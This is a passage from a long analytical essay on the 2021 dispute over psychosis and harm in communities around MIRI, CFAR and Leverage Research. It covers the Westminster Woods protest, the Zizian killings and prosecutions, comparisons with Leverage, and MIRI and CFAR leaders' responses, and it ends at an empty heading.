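It is weaker evidence than she thought. Most people who knew of the deaths probably had no inside information, and some may have kept quiet out of respect for the families. Guidelines on writing about suicide also advise against detailed accounts and simple explanations, because these can encourage imitation. A short announcement without a link to a disturbing last essay roughly follows those guidelines.

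Two other pieces of Taylor's evidence are stronger. LaSota did demand secrecy, though that mainly reflects on LaSota. Someone who was with Taylor early in her own psychosis also confirmed to her that if she had died, most of the relevant information would probably never have reached the internet, partly because of concerns about reputation and partly because people would have feared that looking into it too closely might make others insane. This was speculation, but the person knew the circle and the case.

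"Cover-up" suggests that people coordinated, and Taylor doesn't show that they did. "Distributed" is more accurate, because many people could each decide not to talk, for reasons that seemed considerate, and together leave others with the same ideas and habits unaware of what had gone wrong. Taylor argued that learning how someone else became ill helps protect people, particularly those who have read the same things. She also pointed out that survivors can still describe their state of mind, so nobody has to rely on guesses about the dead.

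### The protest at Westminster Woods

On Friday 15 November 2019, CFAR was hosting a weekend for past workshop participants at Westminster Woods, a forest camp in Sonoma County, north of San Francisco. At about 3:40 p.m., deputies responded to a call about unwanted people there. In a statement the following Monday, *Four arrested at Friday's Westminster Woods protest* (2019), the Sonoma County Sheriff's Office said the protesters had blocked both entrances with vehicles and nobody could leave. They wore black robes, gloves and Guy Fawkes masks, and one carried pepper spray.

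The sheriff's office thanked the camp's staff for calling, and the Healdsburg Tribune's *Weird goings on at Westminster Woods* also attributed the call to camp employees. Staff members also reported seeing one of the protesters with what they believed was a gun, according to The Press Democrat's *Deputies working to identify suspects in Camp Meeker incident* (2019). Officers searched every building and found no gun.

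The police response was large because someone had reported a gun. A party of 24 children from Marin County was on a ropes course about a mile from the CFAR group. A SWAT team took about 36 people out in an armored vehicle, and officers evacuated about 50 in all. A lieutenant told The Press Democrat that the police had responded as they would to an armed person at a schoolyard. He also said the protesters had used "some force", but he didn't elaborate.

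Deputies arrested LaSota and three others, including Emma Borhanian and a person named Leatham. The alleged felonies were child endangerment, false imprisonment and conspiracy, and the lesser charges were trespassing, resisting arrest and wearing a mask while committing a crime. Bail was $50,000 each. The lieutenant first said that a fifth person had backed out of the plan when it went too far, but by Monday the Sheriff's Office said he had claimed to be a reporter and had committed no crime.

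The protesters complained about CFAR's competence and honesty. *Four people in Guy Fawkes masks scare Sonoma retreat* (SFist, 2019) quotes their flyer, in which they wrote that CFAR developed hardly any new techniques for thinking, and that its founding premise, that people lacked the tools to think, had proved false long ago. CFAR's organizers knew two of the four and had told them to stay away from its events. One organizer, Adam Scholl, described the protest as "aggressive but non-violent protest theatre" and said that he and his colleagues didn't fully understand the reasons for it. The sheriff's office denied that the protest had been peaceful.

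Taylor first heard that someone close to CFAR had called the police and falsely told them that the protesters had a gun. By October 2021 she had learned otherwise, and wrote that camp administrators had made the call, not CFAR people, although a CFAR executive had called the police about the group earlier. She thought the protesters had taken an unnecessary risk, but the episode had made her afraid of "violently authoritarian responses to whistleblowing".

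The news reports give little support to that fear. Taylor mentions the masks and the pamphlets but leaves out the blocked exits and the children. Given those details, the police seem to have been reacting to a possible gunman, not to criticism of CFAR. The false version matters more for understanding her state of mind, because for a time she believed that someone near CFAR would lie to the police about a critic, which probably made the decision to publish harder.

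The outcome of the charges is only partly clear. According to *Westminster Woods Protest*, a public wiki page whose editors warn that an AI wrote most of it, the Press Democrat reported that prosecutors had reduced some of the felonies to misdemeanors by 19 November and that bail had fallen to $10,000 for some of the four. Leatham's case went on for years. For *How a California math genius spiraled into Zizian ideology and violence* (2025), Open Vallejo reviewed nearly 1,000 pages of court documents and transcripts and found repeated delays, disrupted hearings and attempts to disqualify judges. Borhanian died in 2022. These reports don't give a final outcome for LaSota or the fourth protester.

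### Blaming LaSota

Taylor didn't defend everything the group did, but she argued in December 2021 that LaSota was easy to blame because central Berkeley rationalists already thought badly of her, and that more respected people were doing or encouraging some of the same things. Her main example is the first death. LaSota had demanded a promise of secrecy about an idea that might be dangerous to know. Taylor says this followed from what community leaders generally asked of people, whether or not they would have approved of this particular secret. The circumstances of the death also involved advance commitments and a kind of extortion, both close to subjects that MIRI's leaders studied mathematically and kept confidential.

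Taylor's own experience supports her on this point. When she was afraid that a MIRI executive might have her killed, she worked through the game theory of giving in to someone with a gun. She had researched how different decision theories respond to extortion, and she says that research "came to life". She wasn't a member of LaSota's group, so the theory could evidently become personal and frightening for someone who had met it at work.

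Studying how an ideal agent would respond to a threat is very different from deciding to escalate every quarrel. Taylor doesn't claim that MIRI's leaders recommended escalating quarrels, or that anyone at MIRI or CFAR encouraged half-brain sleep or the belief that each person is two people. Her argument explains the secrecy and the moral pressure of being told that one might be bad for the future, but not the practices that seem most likely to have made people ill.

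Alexander's view that the group came out of Vassar's circle doesn't explain those practices either. LaSota and Vassar both thought CFAR was corrupt, but so did Taylor and others. Vassar's known views don't include anything like the theory of the two halves or a duty to escalate, so the group's most distinctive ideas seem to have been its own.

Brennan mainly blames those ideas. Members had argued seriously and coherently for their version of decision theory for years before anyone was hurt, and isolation and lack of sleep then made it seem more reasonable. Brennan admits that this is speculative, because the group has no former members who could describe it from inside. Taylor's first post adds a factor missing from Brennan's explanation. She thought the group "seems to have selected for high scrupulosity" and had done nothing to soften its effects. A theory that people should care equally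 about all sentient life will appeal most to those who already feel guilty, who are also the people it is most likely to hurt.

### The killings and the prosecutions

News organizations have linked the group to six deaths between 2022 and 2025. Two of the dead were associated with the group, so its members are not accused of murdering all six.

The first death followed a dispute over an eviction. According to Courthouse News's summary of the prosecutors' case, Borhanian, Leatham and a third tenant were living in box trucks on a lot in Vallejo, California, in 2022. Two days before the sheriff was due to evict them, the third tenant asked the landlord, Curtis Lind, for help with a leak. Someone hit Lind on the head, and he woke with a sword through his torso and all three tenants standing over him with knives. He drew a gun, killed Borhanian and wounded Leatham. Prosecutors charged the two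 surviving tenants with attempted murder, and with murder on the theory that they were responsible for Borhanian's death.

Lind was going to testify at their trial, but he was killed in January 2025. Courthouse News reported later that year that Maximilian Snyder was awaiting trial for Lind's murder. According to Brennan, Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota before his arrest beyond reading her blog.

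In June 2026, a Pennsylvania prosecutor charged Michelle Zajko with two counts of first-degree murder and other offenses over the 2022 killing of her parents, Alan Keays reported for the Vermont news site VTDigger in *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged* (2026). Both that article and ABC News's *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026) describe her as a member of the group.

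The other two deaths came on 20 January 2025, when gunfire during a traffic stop in Coventry, Vermont, killed David Maland, a US Border Patrol agent, and a passenger in the car he had stopped. Federal prosecutors accuse the driver, Teresa Youngblut, of killing Maland. In July 2026 Youngblut's lawyers questioned the accuracy of the official accounts of the shooting (Keays 2026, *'Substantial concerns'*). In September the case had its first hearing in more than a year. The judge, worried about how slowly the two sides were exchanging evidence, set another hearing for 23 November, and Youngblut could face the death penalty if convicted (Keays 2026, *'If you can't do it, I'll do it'*).

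Police arrested LaSota in Maryland in February 2025 for trespassing and having a handgun in a vehicle. When Courthouse News wrote about her that year, nobody had charged her with any of the killings. *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) reports that in November 2026 she was still facing a federal gun prosecution in Maryland and would represent herself. None of these reports describes a conviction for a killing.

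### Relevance to the 2021 dispute

The killings are poor evidence about what made Taylor and others ill in 2017. They began five years later, after the group had broken with CFAR, and the people accused never worked for CFAR or MIRI. Taylor and Alexander were also arguing about the causes of a different harm, psychosis, and someone can commit murder or believe in a very bad decision theory without being psychotic. The trials may establish who did what, but the courts have little reason to examine where the group's ideas came from.

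Rationalist essays may have been necessary for LaSota's group to exist, but they can't explain why these few readers acted as they did. Many thousands of people have read the same essays, and only a handful are accused of violence. Someone could still argue that a community which produces such a group must have something wrong with it, since rationalist writing encourages people to follow an argument to its conclusion even when the conclusion is strange, and LaSota's group did that with unusual determination.

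If Brennan's account is right, Snyder's case also complicates the idea that harm requires a charismatic person to be physically present. But LaSota's blog had many readers, and a man who might have turned to violence anyway could have found his reasons there, so the case doesn't separate influence from selection any better than the earlier ones do.

The two suicides are more closely related to the original dispute. Both people had long been part of LessWrong, at least one died within about two years of Taylor's breakdown, and Taylor recognized in them the scrupulosity and attempts at self-repair that preceded her own illness. The first suicide also involved experiments with sleep, and Taylor had gone three nights without sleep just before her hallucinations. An investigator who had compared these cases with hers in 2018 would have had an obvious reason to warn people about losing sleep, whoever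 was to blame for the ideas that kept them awake.

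## The comparison with Leverage Research

In her first post, Taylor likened the harms that Zoe Curzi had described at Leverage Research to her own memories of MIRI and CFAR. If the comparison is accurate, organizations with different leaders and methods hurt people in similar ways, which makes Vassar's influence a less likely explanation. Many readers, including several people who had worked at CFAR, thought the comparison was inaccurate.

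### Curzi's account of Leverage

Geoff Anders led Leverage. Asterisk reports that its researchers lived together and mostly socialized and dated within the group, and that Leverage handled their meals, transport and mail.

Curzi wrote that a few months after she joined, the supervisor who had recruited her told her privately that Anders might well be the best philosopher who had ever lived. She described Leverage's strategy for saving the world as depending on "highly moldable young people self-transforming into Elon Musks". They would do this using Connection Theory, Anders's account of how a person's goals and beliefs fit together, and charting, in which people diagrammed these connections to find and fix their problems.

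According to *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, a LessWrong post, Leverage expected everyone on its payroll to have such sessions with a supervising trainer. The post says that some outsiders found charting very helpful, but some people who did a lot of it at Leverage reported feeling fragmented and having trouble reversing this. Curzi added that trainers often lived with the people they worked on, made funding decisions about them or relied on them for friendship. People debugged their subordinates but never their superiors.

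Leverage's researchers also came to believe that mental processes could pass from one person to another through tiny facial expressions and other unconscious signals. They called these processes demons, at first as a metaphor. Over time, many became convinced that the occult could really influence people, and staff had to work around colleagues' beliefs about magic even to decide whose turn it was to buy groceries. One outsider recalled that a friend at Leverage was not allowed to visit their partner while "infected with objects".

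When the group broke up, Anders asked people to agree informally not to speak badly of it. Curzi wrote that he told her everyone else had signed, which she took as pressure. A commenter cited an email saying that just over half of its recipients had signed, although some recipients had probably never been asked. Curzi said it took her years after leaving to trust her own judgment again.

Someone who visited Leverage for a couple of months in 2014 supported much of this. In *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research*, the visitor remembered people working about 80 hours a week and planning to become figures like Musk and take over the world. The visitor didn't encounter demons or any agreement to keep quiet, which fits reports that Leverage became much stranger in 2018 and 2019. But a defender of Leverage complained that the "common knowledge" post contained insinuations and some false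 statements, and said that hostility toward Leverage had made it hard to defend online.

### Taylor's parallels

In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Taylor acknowledges that MIRI was milder than Leverage in some respects. It put less time pressure on its staff, and she never had the severely overbooked calendar that Curzi described. Nobody pressured her to sign an agreement like Leverage's. She offers MIRI's secrecy about research as the nearest equivalent, but a researcher who can't discuss a colleague's project can still say that her boss treated her badly, which is the kind of statement the Leverage agreement was meant to prevent. Taylor's better evidence for the comparison is that executives discouraged her from revealing things that would harm MIRI's and CFAR's "brand".

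She also lost touch with old friends and family, as Curzi had, because they didn't understand why her work seemed so important. Both organizations had a plan for saving the world, though Soares said MIRI's was only an example of what a plan might look like.

Coaching is probably the closest parallel, since people with power over their colleagues sometimes debugged them at CFAR too. But one of Salamon's colleagues estimated that superiors at Leverage spent at least ten times as many hours debugging subordinates as superiors at CFAR did. PhoenixFriend also likened CFAR's goal factoring to Leverage's charting, but Sabien saw little resemblance. Goal factoring doesn't require a theory of the whole mind.

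Taylor admired something about how Leverage ended. A former member credited Anders with closing the original group when he realized he couldn't handle the situation, which hurt people but stopped the harm from getting worse. Taylor thought MIRI and CFAR were also changing their story about themselves, but less visibly.

### Beliefs about unique importance

Curzi used "rarity narrative" to mean the belief that a group or its leader is so exceptional that the world depends on them. Taylor thought MIRI had one too. Its researchers hoped to work out a complete formal theory of values, decisions and knowledge before everyone else combined could build AGI, which the leaders thought would probably happen in less than 20 years.

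Taylor also guessed that many people at MIRI would have called Yudkowsky a better philosopher than Kant, although she didn't remember anyone saying so and thought nobody there had bothered to read Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason*. Aella, a close friend of Curzi's who had lived with her while she prepared her account, objected that this encouraged readers to equate Yudkowsky's status at MIRI with Anders's at Leverage. Aella was right, because Curzi reported what a supervisor had told her, while Taylor was guessing what people might have said if asked.

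The evidence of such a belief is better at CFAR. PhoenixFriend said people there thought of themselves as the only ones really trying to figure things out, and felt they would have nowhere worthwhile to go if they left. Sabien confirmed that this attitude existed and said it had bothered him. He remembered arguing with a colleague who credited Bay Area rationalists with perhaps 1%, or perhaps 10%, of the world's capacity to get things done.

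But Sabien didn't think Salamon encouraged people to revere her. An idea for a class got a lot of discussion if she found it interesting, but its author could keep working on it alone if she found it boring. He thought colleagues freely chose to defer to her, and he had several times seen her try hard to stop them from relying on her first reaction. This is very different from the account of Leverage, in which a new recruit was told that the leader's existence was a historical event.

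Taylor suggests checking such beliefs rather than giving them up, by comparing the great thinker's published work with what other people have written, following the citations, and reading some of the classics. This is good advice for judging Yudkowsky's essays, but it was little use for judging MIRI's newer research because MIRI hadn't published it.

### Open talk about strange experiences

Taylor thought Leverage had done better in one respect, because people there could say they felt someone had planted something in their minds and be taken seriously. Around MIRI and CFAR, she said, people talked about such things covertly and called anyone who believed in them crazy, so the people most troubled by these ideas struggled with them alone and became more ill. She inferred from the hospitalizations and the jailing among people around MIRI and CFAR that Leverage had coped better, unless it had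 similar cases she didn't know about.

That condition matters because Taylor may not have heard of Leverage's worst cases. Leverage had asked its members not to criticize it, and former members found it hard to talk about. The former members she knew often seemed curious about what they had been through, even if it had traumatized them, but they were people willing to talk to her about it.

One of Curzi's examples was a psychotic break at Leverage, which Taylor found tame compared with her own. Aella thought Taylor had missed Curzi's complaint, which was that Leverage had treated the break as an *achievement*. Treating a break this way may make a frightened person feel less alone, but it also gives other members a reason to want the same experience.

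Taylor concedes that Leverage had large problems with these discussions and perhaps pushed people to agree on more than they could know. Later interviews in Asterisk make the outcome look worse than she suggests. Belief in demons became mixed up with existing quarrels, and Leverage split into factions that fought with occult rituals. Open discussion may still have helped some individuals, but it didn't keep the group's beliefs realistic.

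### How much worse Leverage was

Salamon at first said that Taylor's post spoke for her. This dismayed her colleagues, one of whom said she had privately agreed that Leverage was much worse. Salamon then imagined a random secular American, or a random LessWrong reader, watching the life of someone on Leverage's psychology team in 2018–2019 and the life of a typical MIRI or CFAR employee. She guessed that the observer would be "at least 10x more horrified" by the life at Leverage.

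She said she was comparing what people had told her was the worst part of Leverage with an average job at MIRI or CFAR. A fairer test would compare the worst parts of each. Her colleague partly did this when he said that the most harmful debugging he knew of at CFAR was less harmful than what Curzi described. He had originally called Leverage "an order of magnitude worse", but changed this to "substantially worse" because the number sounded rigorous without measuring anything in particular. He thought the urgency, however, was greater at MIRI because of its AGI timelines. He wrote that the overall pressure at MIRI and Leverage might have been similar, though he didn't know either well enough to be confident.

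A second CFAR colleague went through the differences one at a time:

- CFAR had no agreement against criticizing it, and its staff criticized it more often than they praised it.
- Only about three people had ever had jobs that involved the kind of debugging Salamon now regretted.
- Other staff rarely debugged each other, and when they did it was voluntary and fairly symmetrical. He guessed that Salamon had debugged him about three times for every two times he had debugged her.
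- CFAR trained its workshop mentors at length in how to avoid causing psychological harm.

Salamon agreed about criticism, and said that CFAR tried less than most organizations to control what its staff said. But she thought he had understated how many people debugging affected and how bad it sometimes was. She mentioned someone on the edge of the staff in the early years who had left CFAR for a mental institution. She thought this was definitely connected with stress at work and plausibly with the way CFAR handled debugging and trial periods, as well as with an undisclosed existing condition. Her admission is credible because she had strong reason to leave the case out, but it is only one case, with more than one likely cause.

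Someone who had friends at Leverage and had worked for both MIRI and CFAR, though never as core staff, was "really very confident" that Leverage had harmed more people and in a different way, at least since mid-2017. This person also noticed that MIRI and CFAR employees were openly discussing the charges against them, while Leverage's people seemed to be protecting its reputation. Another participant answered that far more people had some experience of CFAR. That may explain the number of comments, but not why former Leverage members found it so hard to speak. One outsider lost a friend at Leverage by breaking a promise of privacy to get a second opinion on what the friend had said.

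Some objected to discussing the organizations through a comparison. A former CFAR employee found it awkward to say that his own debugging had been mostly harmless, because in this context it sounded like excusing Leverage, and equally awkward to criticize CFAR, because it sounded like calling CFAR as bad as Leverage. He would have preferred to establish what had happened at each place before looking for common causes. He then reconsidered, because the comparison at least made it harder for people to condemn Leverage and feel good about themselves, but years later he returned to his original view. Aella and others also resented that Taylor's post had drawn attention away from Curzi's. Taylor's post soon had more than three times as many comments, and Salamon said she knew of a couple of people who had put off writing about Leverage because of it.

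If these critics are right, the institutional explanation has a problem. Leverage had more coaching by superiors, more isolation and more reverence for its leader than MIRI or CFAR. If those conditions were enough to make people psychotic, Leverage should have had more psychotic episodes, but nobody in these exchanges showed that it did. Former members may have kept quiet about some cases, or Taylor may be right that open discussion protected people. Fear about AI may also have been the most dangerous factor, and MIRI may have had more of it than Leverage.

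### Whether such harm is ordinary

Taylor never claimed that MIRI was unusually bad. She wrote that ordinary corporations often damage their employees' minds, that people call startups cults "with good reason", and that ambitious ideological groups in the San Francisco Bay Area follow a common pattern. In the comments, she said that, as far as she could tell, "normal corporate management is much worse than Leverage".

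One astonished reader said that if Taylor meant this, comparing MIRI with Leverage was a gentler criticism than comparing it with a regular job, and she had underplayed her most important claim. Taylor explained that she meant management in particular. She relied on *Moral Mazes*, a sociologist's study of corporate managers, on Venkatesh Rao's writing about office life, and on conversations with managers who described symptoms of trauma and said they had learned to treat social life as an act. One was a former senior manager at Google whose health seemed worse than Taylor's. But Taylor had never worked in corporate management, and she acknowledged that many workplaces might be fine.

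People with more experience mostly disagreed with her. A research associate funded by MIRI, who had spent 16 years in industry, some of it as a manager and briefly as a founder, had met liars and megalomaniacs but also many honest, hardworking people. She thought most companies were not nearly as bad as Leverage, partly because they had to deliver a real product to real customers. A former Google programmer said the job had certainly traumatized them, but probably not as badly as anything in the two accounts. The 2014 visitor to Leverage, who had also visited several startups, rated how much each organization distorted people's sense of reality. These ratings were only impressions, but Leverage got about 9 and none of the startups, MIRI or CFAR got more than about 7, which is still not very reassuring.

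Salamon's view was closer to Taylor's. She guessed that CFAR and the average workplace each did more than a tenth as much damage to most employees' "basic human capacities" as Leverage had at its worst, mostly in ways people don't notice. A commenter called this extreme and unsupported. He pointed out that Salamon had spent more than ten years mainly among people connected with CFAR, and suggested she might be tempted to believe its faults were common everywhere.

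If the harm is ordinary, neither MIRI's culture nor Vassar is needed to explain it. This is plausible for guilt, cynicism and exhaustion, which many people get from their jobs, but much less plausible for psychosis. The population rates used earlier to estimate how many breakdowns to expect already include people with bad managers, so ordinary bad management can't account for a number well above those rates.

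Taylor and some friends once compared working at MIRI or Leverage with serving in the US Marines. They thought the Marines were probably worse overall but had the advantage of being open about dominating their recruits. Someone who joins a group of idealists to save the world is less prepared for a power struggle, and may be more likely to blame herself for it.

The research associate suggested that the work itself was hazardous, because alignment researchers live with the possibility of disaster and a heavy sense of responsibility, and often have to think about questions that undermine their basic assumptions about life. She added that many of them, herself included, arrive with mental health problems. If she is right, neither Leverage nor a large corporation is a good comparison for MIRI. Other alignment groups would be better, but nobody in the discussion compared their rates of illness.

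### The Asterisk interviews

In August 2025 Ozy Brennan wrote in Asterisk about groups in or near the rationalist community, after speaking with ten people associated with them. The groups included Leverage, LaSota's circle and Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival. Brennan thinks the community as a whole works remarkably well but has produced perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs.

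Brennan partly blames the Sequences, which seem to promise that readers can learn to think better and join an elite that shapes the future. That promise appeals most to people with serious problems, many of whom have little money and nowhere else to go. One interviewee had seen people have very different experiences at the same organization, depending largely on whether they felt secure enough to push back or leave. Taylor had better alternatives than most, including an offer from Google, but they didn't protect her.

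Belief in huge stakes makes this worse. If AI may soon end humanity, every personal failing seems to matter enormously, and people who can't find useful work in AI safety may join any project that will take them. Isolation then cuts them off from outsiders who might disagree. At Leverage, research groups kept their work secret from one another, so the healthier groups couldn't check the others, some of which became paranoid about sabotage. This secrecy between groups is a closer parallel to Taylor's complaint about secrecy at MIRI than the silence agreement she chose for the comparison.

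Brennan's most distinctive finding is that people in troubled groups spent their days differently. They described tense conversations about psychology and each other's motives that could last ten hours, including some about what it meant to eat the last chip. Members of Benton House, an early rationalist group house, remembered learning to drive, getting a first programming job and cooking about thirty eggs in a wok. Even within Leverage, teams with practical goals, such as one developing a cryptocurrency, tended to do better than those that spent their time on debugging.

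The causation may partly run the other way, since people who are already fighting have more to discuss. But the pattern fits Taylor's circle in 2017 quite well. She and her friends spent much of their time on debugging and on theories about how other people were broken, while the mathematics she had enjoyed at MIRI was closer to the work Brennan considers healthy. Taylor concluded in 2021 that such groups should talk less about psychology and more about sociology, because people can check claims about events and social networks. Brennan would probably approve only if the groups discussed social networks other than their own.

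Brennan judges CFAR fairly mildly. It sometimes blurred the lines between curriculum development, management and therapy, but it tested its techniques mostly on outside volunteers, for about an hour each, and dropped the ones that didn't seem to help. This is more reassuring about the volunteers than about employees, since Salamon admitted that CFAR had more or less forced some employees into a lot of debugging.

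The interviews also offer some support to both sides of the 2021 dispute. One member of Black Lotus said the group was wonderful whenever its leader was away, which suggests that one person can do most of the damage to a group. But interviewees agreed that Leverage had no single wrongdoer.

Brennan's sample was small, ten people from several groups, and wasn't chosen at random. Brennan is a rationalist whose interviewees included former partners, former clients and the father of a child's best friend. These ties probably made people more candid, but could also have affected whom Brennan approached and believed. Taylor was an interviewee, so the article isn't fully independent of her earlier account. Everyone also knew by then how the groups had turned out, which makes it easy to remember the long conversations as a warning.

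One interviewee doubted that there was anything to explain, since rationalists might be no more dysfunctional than other people, only "more interestingly dysfunctional": a quarrel about demons attracts more attention than one about overtime. Brennan did not rule this out, and could not have done so from ten interviews with people from rationalist groups.

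## What MIRI and CFAR leaders said and changed

Neither MIRI nor CFAR appears to have issued a formal statement about Taylor's posts or opened an inquiry into the breakdowns. Their leaders replied as individuals, mostly in LessWrong comments, and took very different positions. The closest thing to an official reaction was a CFAR board member's request that Salamon clarify something she had written.

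Personal comments can be quicker and franker than an official statement, but they leave nobody responsible for answering the questions that no leader chooses to answer. Readers can reasonably judge the responses by whether leaders answered specific claims, admitted fault, changed a practice, and let outsiders check.

### Soares and Yudkowsky

In his first comment, Soares said he was sad that Taylor's time at MIRI had ended badly, praised two pieces of her research and wished her well. He was reluctant to go further because a former boss disputing a critical post might discourage other people from criticizing their own former employers. He corrected a few points anyway "in the name of honest communication", asked for better ways to handle the problem, and said he didn't plan much back-and-forth.

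Soares thought Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered but had misunderstood him in places. As a public example of her misreading, he cited a tweet in which Yudkowsky said that people who knew how neural networks were solving their most important problems would "never stop screaming". Taylor took this to mean that the truth about these systems would be very upsetting to learn. A commenter explained that Yudkowsky was joking about how unreliable the networks are, but Taylor still couldn't see what else he could have meant. Her reading is close to the commenter's, since the joke works only if the truth is alarming, so the example is weaker than Soares suggested.

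Another commenter worried that employees might hesitate to look for easy solutions if their organization's best-known figure talked like a campaigner. Someone replied that Yudkowsky's personal account wasn't MIRI, which had said almost nothing for four years. The reply exaggerates MIRI's silence, and silence is an odd defense for an organization that people were criticizing for secrecy.

Taylor thanked Soares, said his sympathy made her feel better about the situation, and linked to his comment from her post. In December he replied to her in much more detail and conceded some points. He answered specific claims better than any other leader did, but he addressed only the passages that cited him. Nobody else seems to have responded on MIRI's behalf to the rest, such as Taylor's report that two other former employees had become psychotic.

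Yudkowsky's best-known response was to criticize Taylor's first post for leaving out Alexander's information about Vassar. In *Occupational Infohazards*, Taylor reports that he and others called this omission a large oversight, to the point of being misleading. She doesn't give his reasons, but presumably he thought readers would blame MIRI and CFAR for breakdowns that had another likely cause. Taylor inferred from such reactions that people thought the actual causes of her psychosis were important.

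The criticism is partly fair. Taylor was Vassar's friend and had been talking with him for months before she fell ill. Readers needed to know this to judge her account, even if he turned out not to be the cause, so Alexander's later change of mind doesn't fully excuse the omission. But whether the post was seriously misleading depends on how much Vassar contributed to her illness, and in October 2021 the main evidence for his role was a comment whose author admitted that he lacked hard evidence for parts of it.

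Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, which Taylor was criticizing, and she later guessed that he had contributed more to her psychosis than Vassar had. In the objection she reports, he doesn't address what she wrote about secrecy or pressure at MIRI. Taylor responded to the objection in December by discussing Vassar's influence at length.

### Salamon's admissions

Salamon admitted far more than either of them. She had agreed that CFAR was "corrupt", and a reader and the board member both asked what she meant. At the board member's request, she began with some reassuring facts, saying that nobody had embezzled money or used CFAR's funds for personal purchases. She also guessed that reasonable observers who could watch everything on video would put CFAR in the less corrupt half of American nonprofits of its size and age.

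She used "corruption" to mean that CFAR was far from the sincere effort that a young reader of the Sequences would expect from adults who said they were trying to save the world by learning how to think. She called the corruption systemic and described it as an "abuse of discretion". People had trusted her judgment and that of other leaders, which gave their judgments power inside the organization, but she and the other leaders had then formed those judgments in a way likely to produce worse results.

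She wrote that much of this "came via me personally". She said she had manipulated CFAR's staff by telling them stories about how the world would be more saved if they did one thing or another. She told different people different stories and used their responses to shape new ones. She said she never told anyone anything she believed to be false, but chose what to say in a way that was more manipulative than she let on. She also "hoarded information to have more control of people" and of how far they could pull CFAR's plans in directions she couldn't predict.

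A manager can do this without lying. She might tell one employee that a workshop matters because MIRI could find its next researcher there, and tell another that it matters because it will help the guests think clearly. Both statements may be true, but neither employee learns which aim takes priority if the two aims conflict.

Salamon described herself as often defensive and power-seeking, and said she had flinched away from anything that might force a change. Many colleagues deferred to her when their own reasoning would have led them to do otherwise. She thought they went along partly because they hoped she was doing something good, partly because it was easier, and partly because the work made everyone feel important. Neither she nor they were fully conscious of most of this.

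The damage she described in this comment was that CFAR had wasted good people's time and money, and had made it look as though teaching rationality was bound to achieve little when nobody had properly tried. She didn't say here that her conduct had made anyone ill, though elsewhere in the discussion she acknowledged forced debugging and a connection between CFAR and one person's breakdown.

Her comment still supports part of the institutional explanation, because it confirms that a CFAR leader withheld information and used the mission of saving the world to influence employees. Taylor had complained of similar treatment at MIRI, but her evidence about CFAR was often secondhand. The comment doesn't show that this treatment frightened people or contributed to psychosis.

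Salamon also didn't concede that CFAR was unusually bad. She thought its leaders had mostly copied how other institutions handle management and public relations. She added that ordinary standards were incompatible with what CFAR hoped to achieve, which makes this less of an excuse than it can sound. Her admissions are harder to trust because she says she used to choose facts for their effect. But they are probably sincere, since they hurt her own reputation and she let them stand after a board member asked her to clarify them.

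Salamon welcomed Taylor's post because she read it as an attempt to find patterns shared by many institutions, without ranking people or looking for scapegoats. She noted that Taylor had guessed CFAR was less traumatizing than Google. Salamon had strongly resisted seeing these patterns for most of the previous six years, and the amount of "doublethink" she found in herself on the subject convinced her that Taylor had noticed something real. But she was afraid of making her colleagues look bad, since many of them had made sacrifices at her request.

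### CFAR as a recruiting channel for MIRI

In the same discussion, an onlooker estimated that CFAR was "about 60% a hiring ground for MIRI and only 40% something else". Salamon replied that this had been true for the last few years, with an unclear period during the pandemic, but was no longer true.

The answer confused a reader who had just seen people insist that the two organizations were completely different. A former employee explained that recruiting had been a minor part of CFAR's work until 2018. By 2020, the workshops on AI risk for computer scientists had become one of its two or three most important activities.

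Salamon said MIRI had paid the direct expenses of those workshops and lent researchers to help run them because it needed to hire for particular research programs. She said the workshops hadn't resumed after vaccines became available mainly because MIRI had since discontinued those programs. She was still interested in running similar workshops with other groups.

One participant objected that it was misleading, though probably not intentionally, to answer a criticism of CFAR's recent years by saying that the criticism wasn't true in October 2021. The objection is fair, because CFAR had stopped recruiting for MIRI mainly when MIRI stopped paying for it, not because anyone had decided that recruiting was harming people. But the 60% figure is poor evidence about the breakdowns of 2017, because it describes a period after Taylor had left MIRI and fallen ill.

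CFAR's funding probably tied it to MIRI more closely than its mix of programs did. In a late 2025 fundraising post, CFAR said that a large majority of its donations from 2012 to 2020 came from donors concerned about AI risk, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help in other ways. So even when most of its classes had nothing to do with AI, CFAR depended on donors who wanted it to produce people to work on AI risk.

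Someone who had worked on the recruiting workshops later described the conflict this created. The workshops were openly part of a long job interview, yet about a quarter of the content was circling. Staff might spend days in deep personal conversations with a guest, sincerely trying to help, and then quickly decide in a meeting that the guest wasn't good enough. This person admitted that this could feel callous, but thought the staff had handled it well overall. He knew of no guest they had exploited or treated badly, and said unhappy guests had mostly felt the workshop was a waste of time.

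In October 2021, Salamon also said that CFAR had begun paying by the hour instead of by salary, so that people wouldn't feel obliged to fill their time with vaguely useful activity. It now let staff and trained instructors use its venue and money for projects they cared about. It was also taking more care not to let her or anyone else speak for the group, or organize people around a shared story they had to pretend to believe. These changes address what she had confessed to, though some began before Taylor's post.

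### The 2022 explanations

In 2022 Salamon wrote two posts about what had gone wrong, *Narrative Syncing* and *My low-quality thoughts on why CFAR didn't get farther*. Narrative syncing is talk that sounds like sharing information but mainly serves to get a group to tell the same story. If a leader says "we think AI risk is the most important problem", a new recruit may not know whether she can dispute the claim or must accept it to belong.

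In her other post, Salamon looked for conditions that would pull any such group off course, such as people in many fields gaining more from social manipulation than from clear thinking. She said she had avoided explanations based on one person's unusual weaknesses because she wanted to help whoever tried next, possibly herself. The former employee who writes as Unreal worried that a casual reader would conclude that CFAR hadn't been very good, or that its problems were easy to fix. Unreal thought the task was extraordinarily hard, but also that CFAR had suffered partly from "its own cowardice".

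These explanations are useful to anyone planning a similar organization, but Salamon says less about responsibility in them than she did in her 2021 comment. They also mainly explain why CFAR didn't make people more rational, not why some people around it became ill. She came closer to addressing the illnesses when she later wrote that fear and urgency about AI had helped create "tricky dynamics" at CFAR. She wasn't satisfied with either of the 2022 posts.

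### The new workshops

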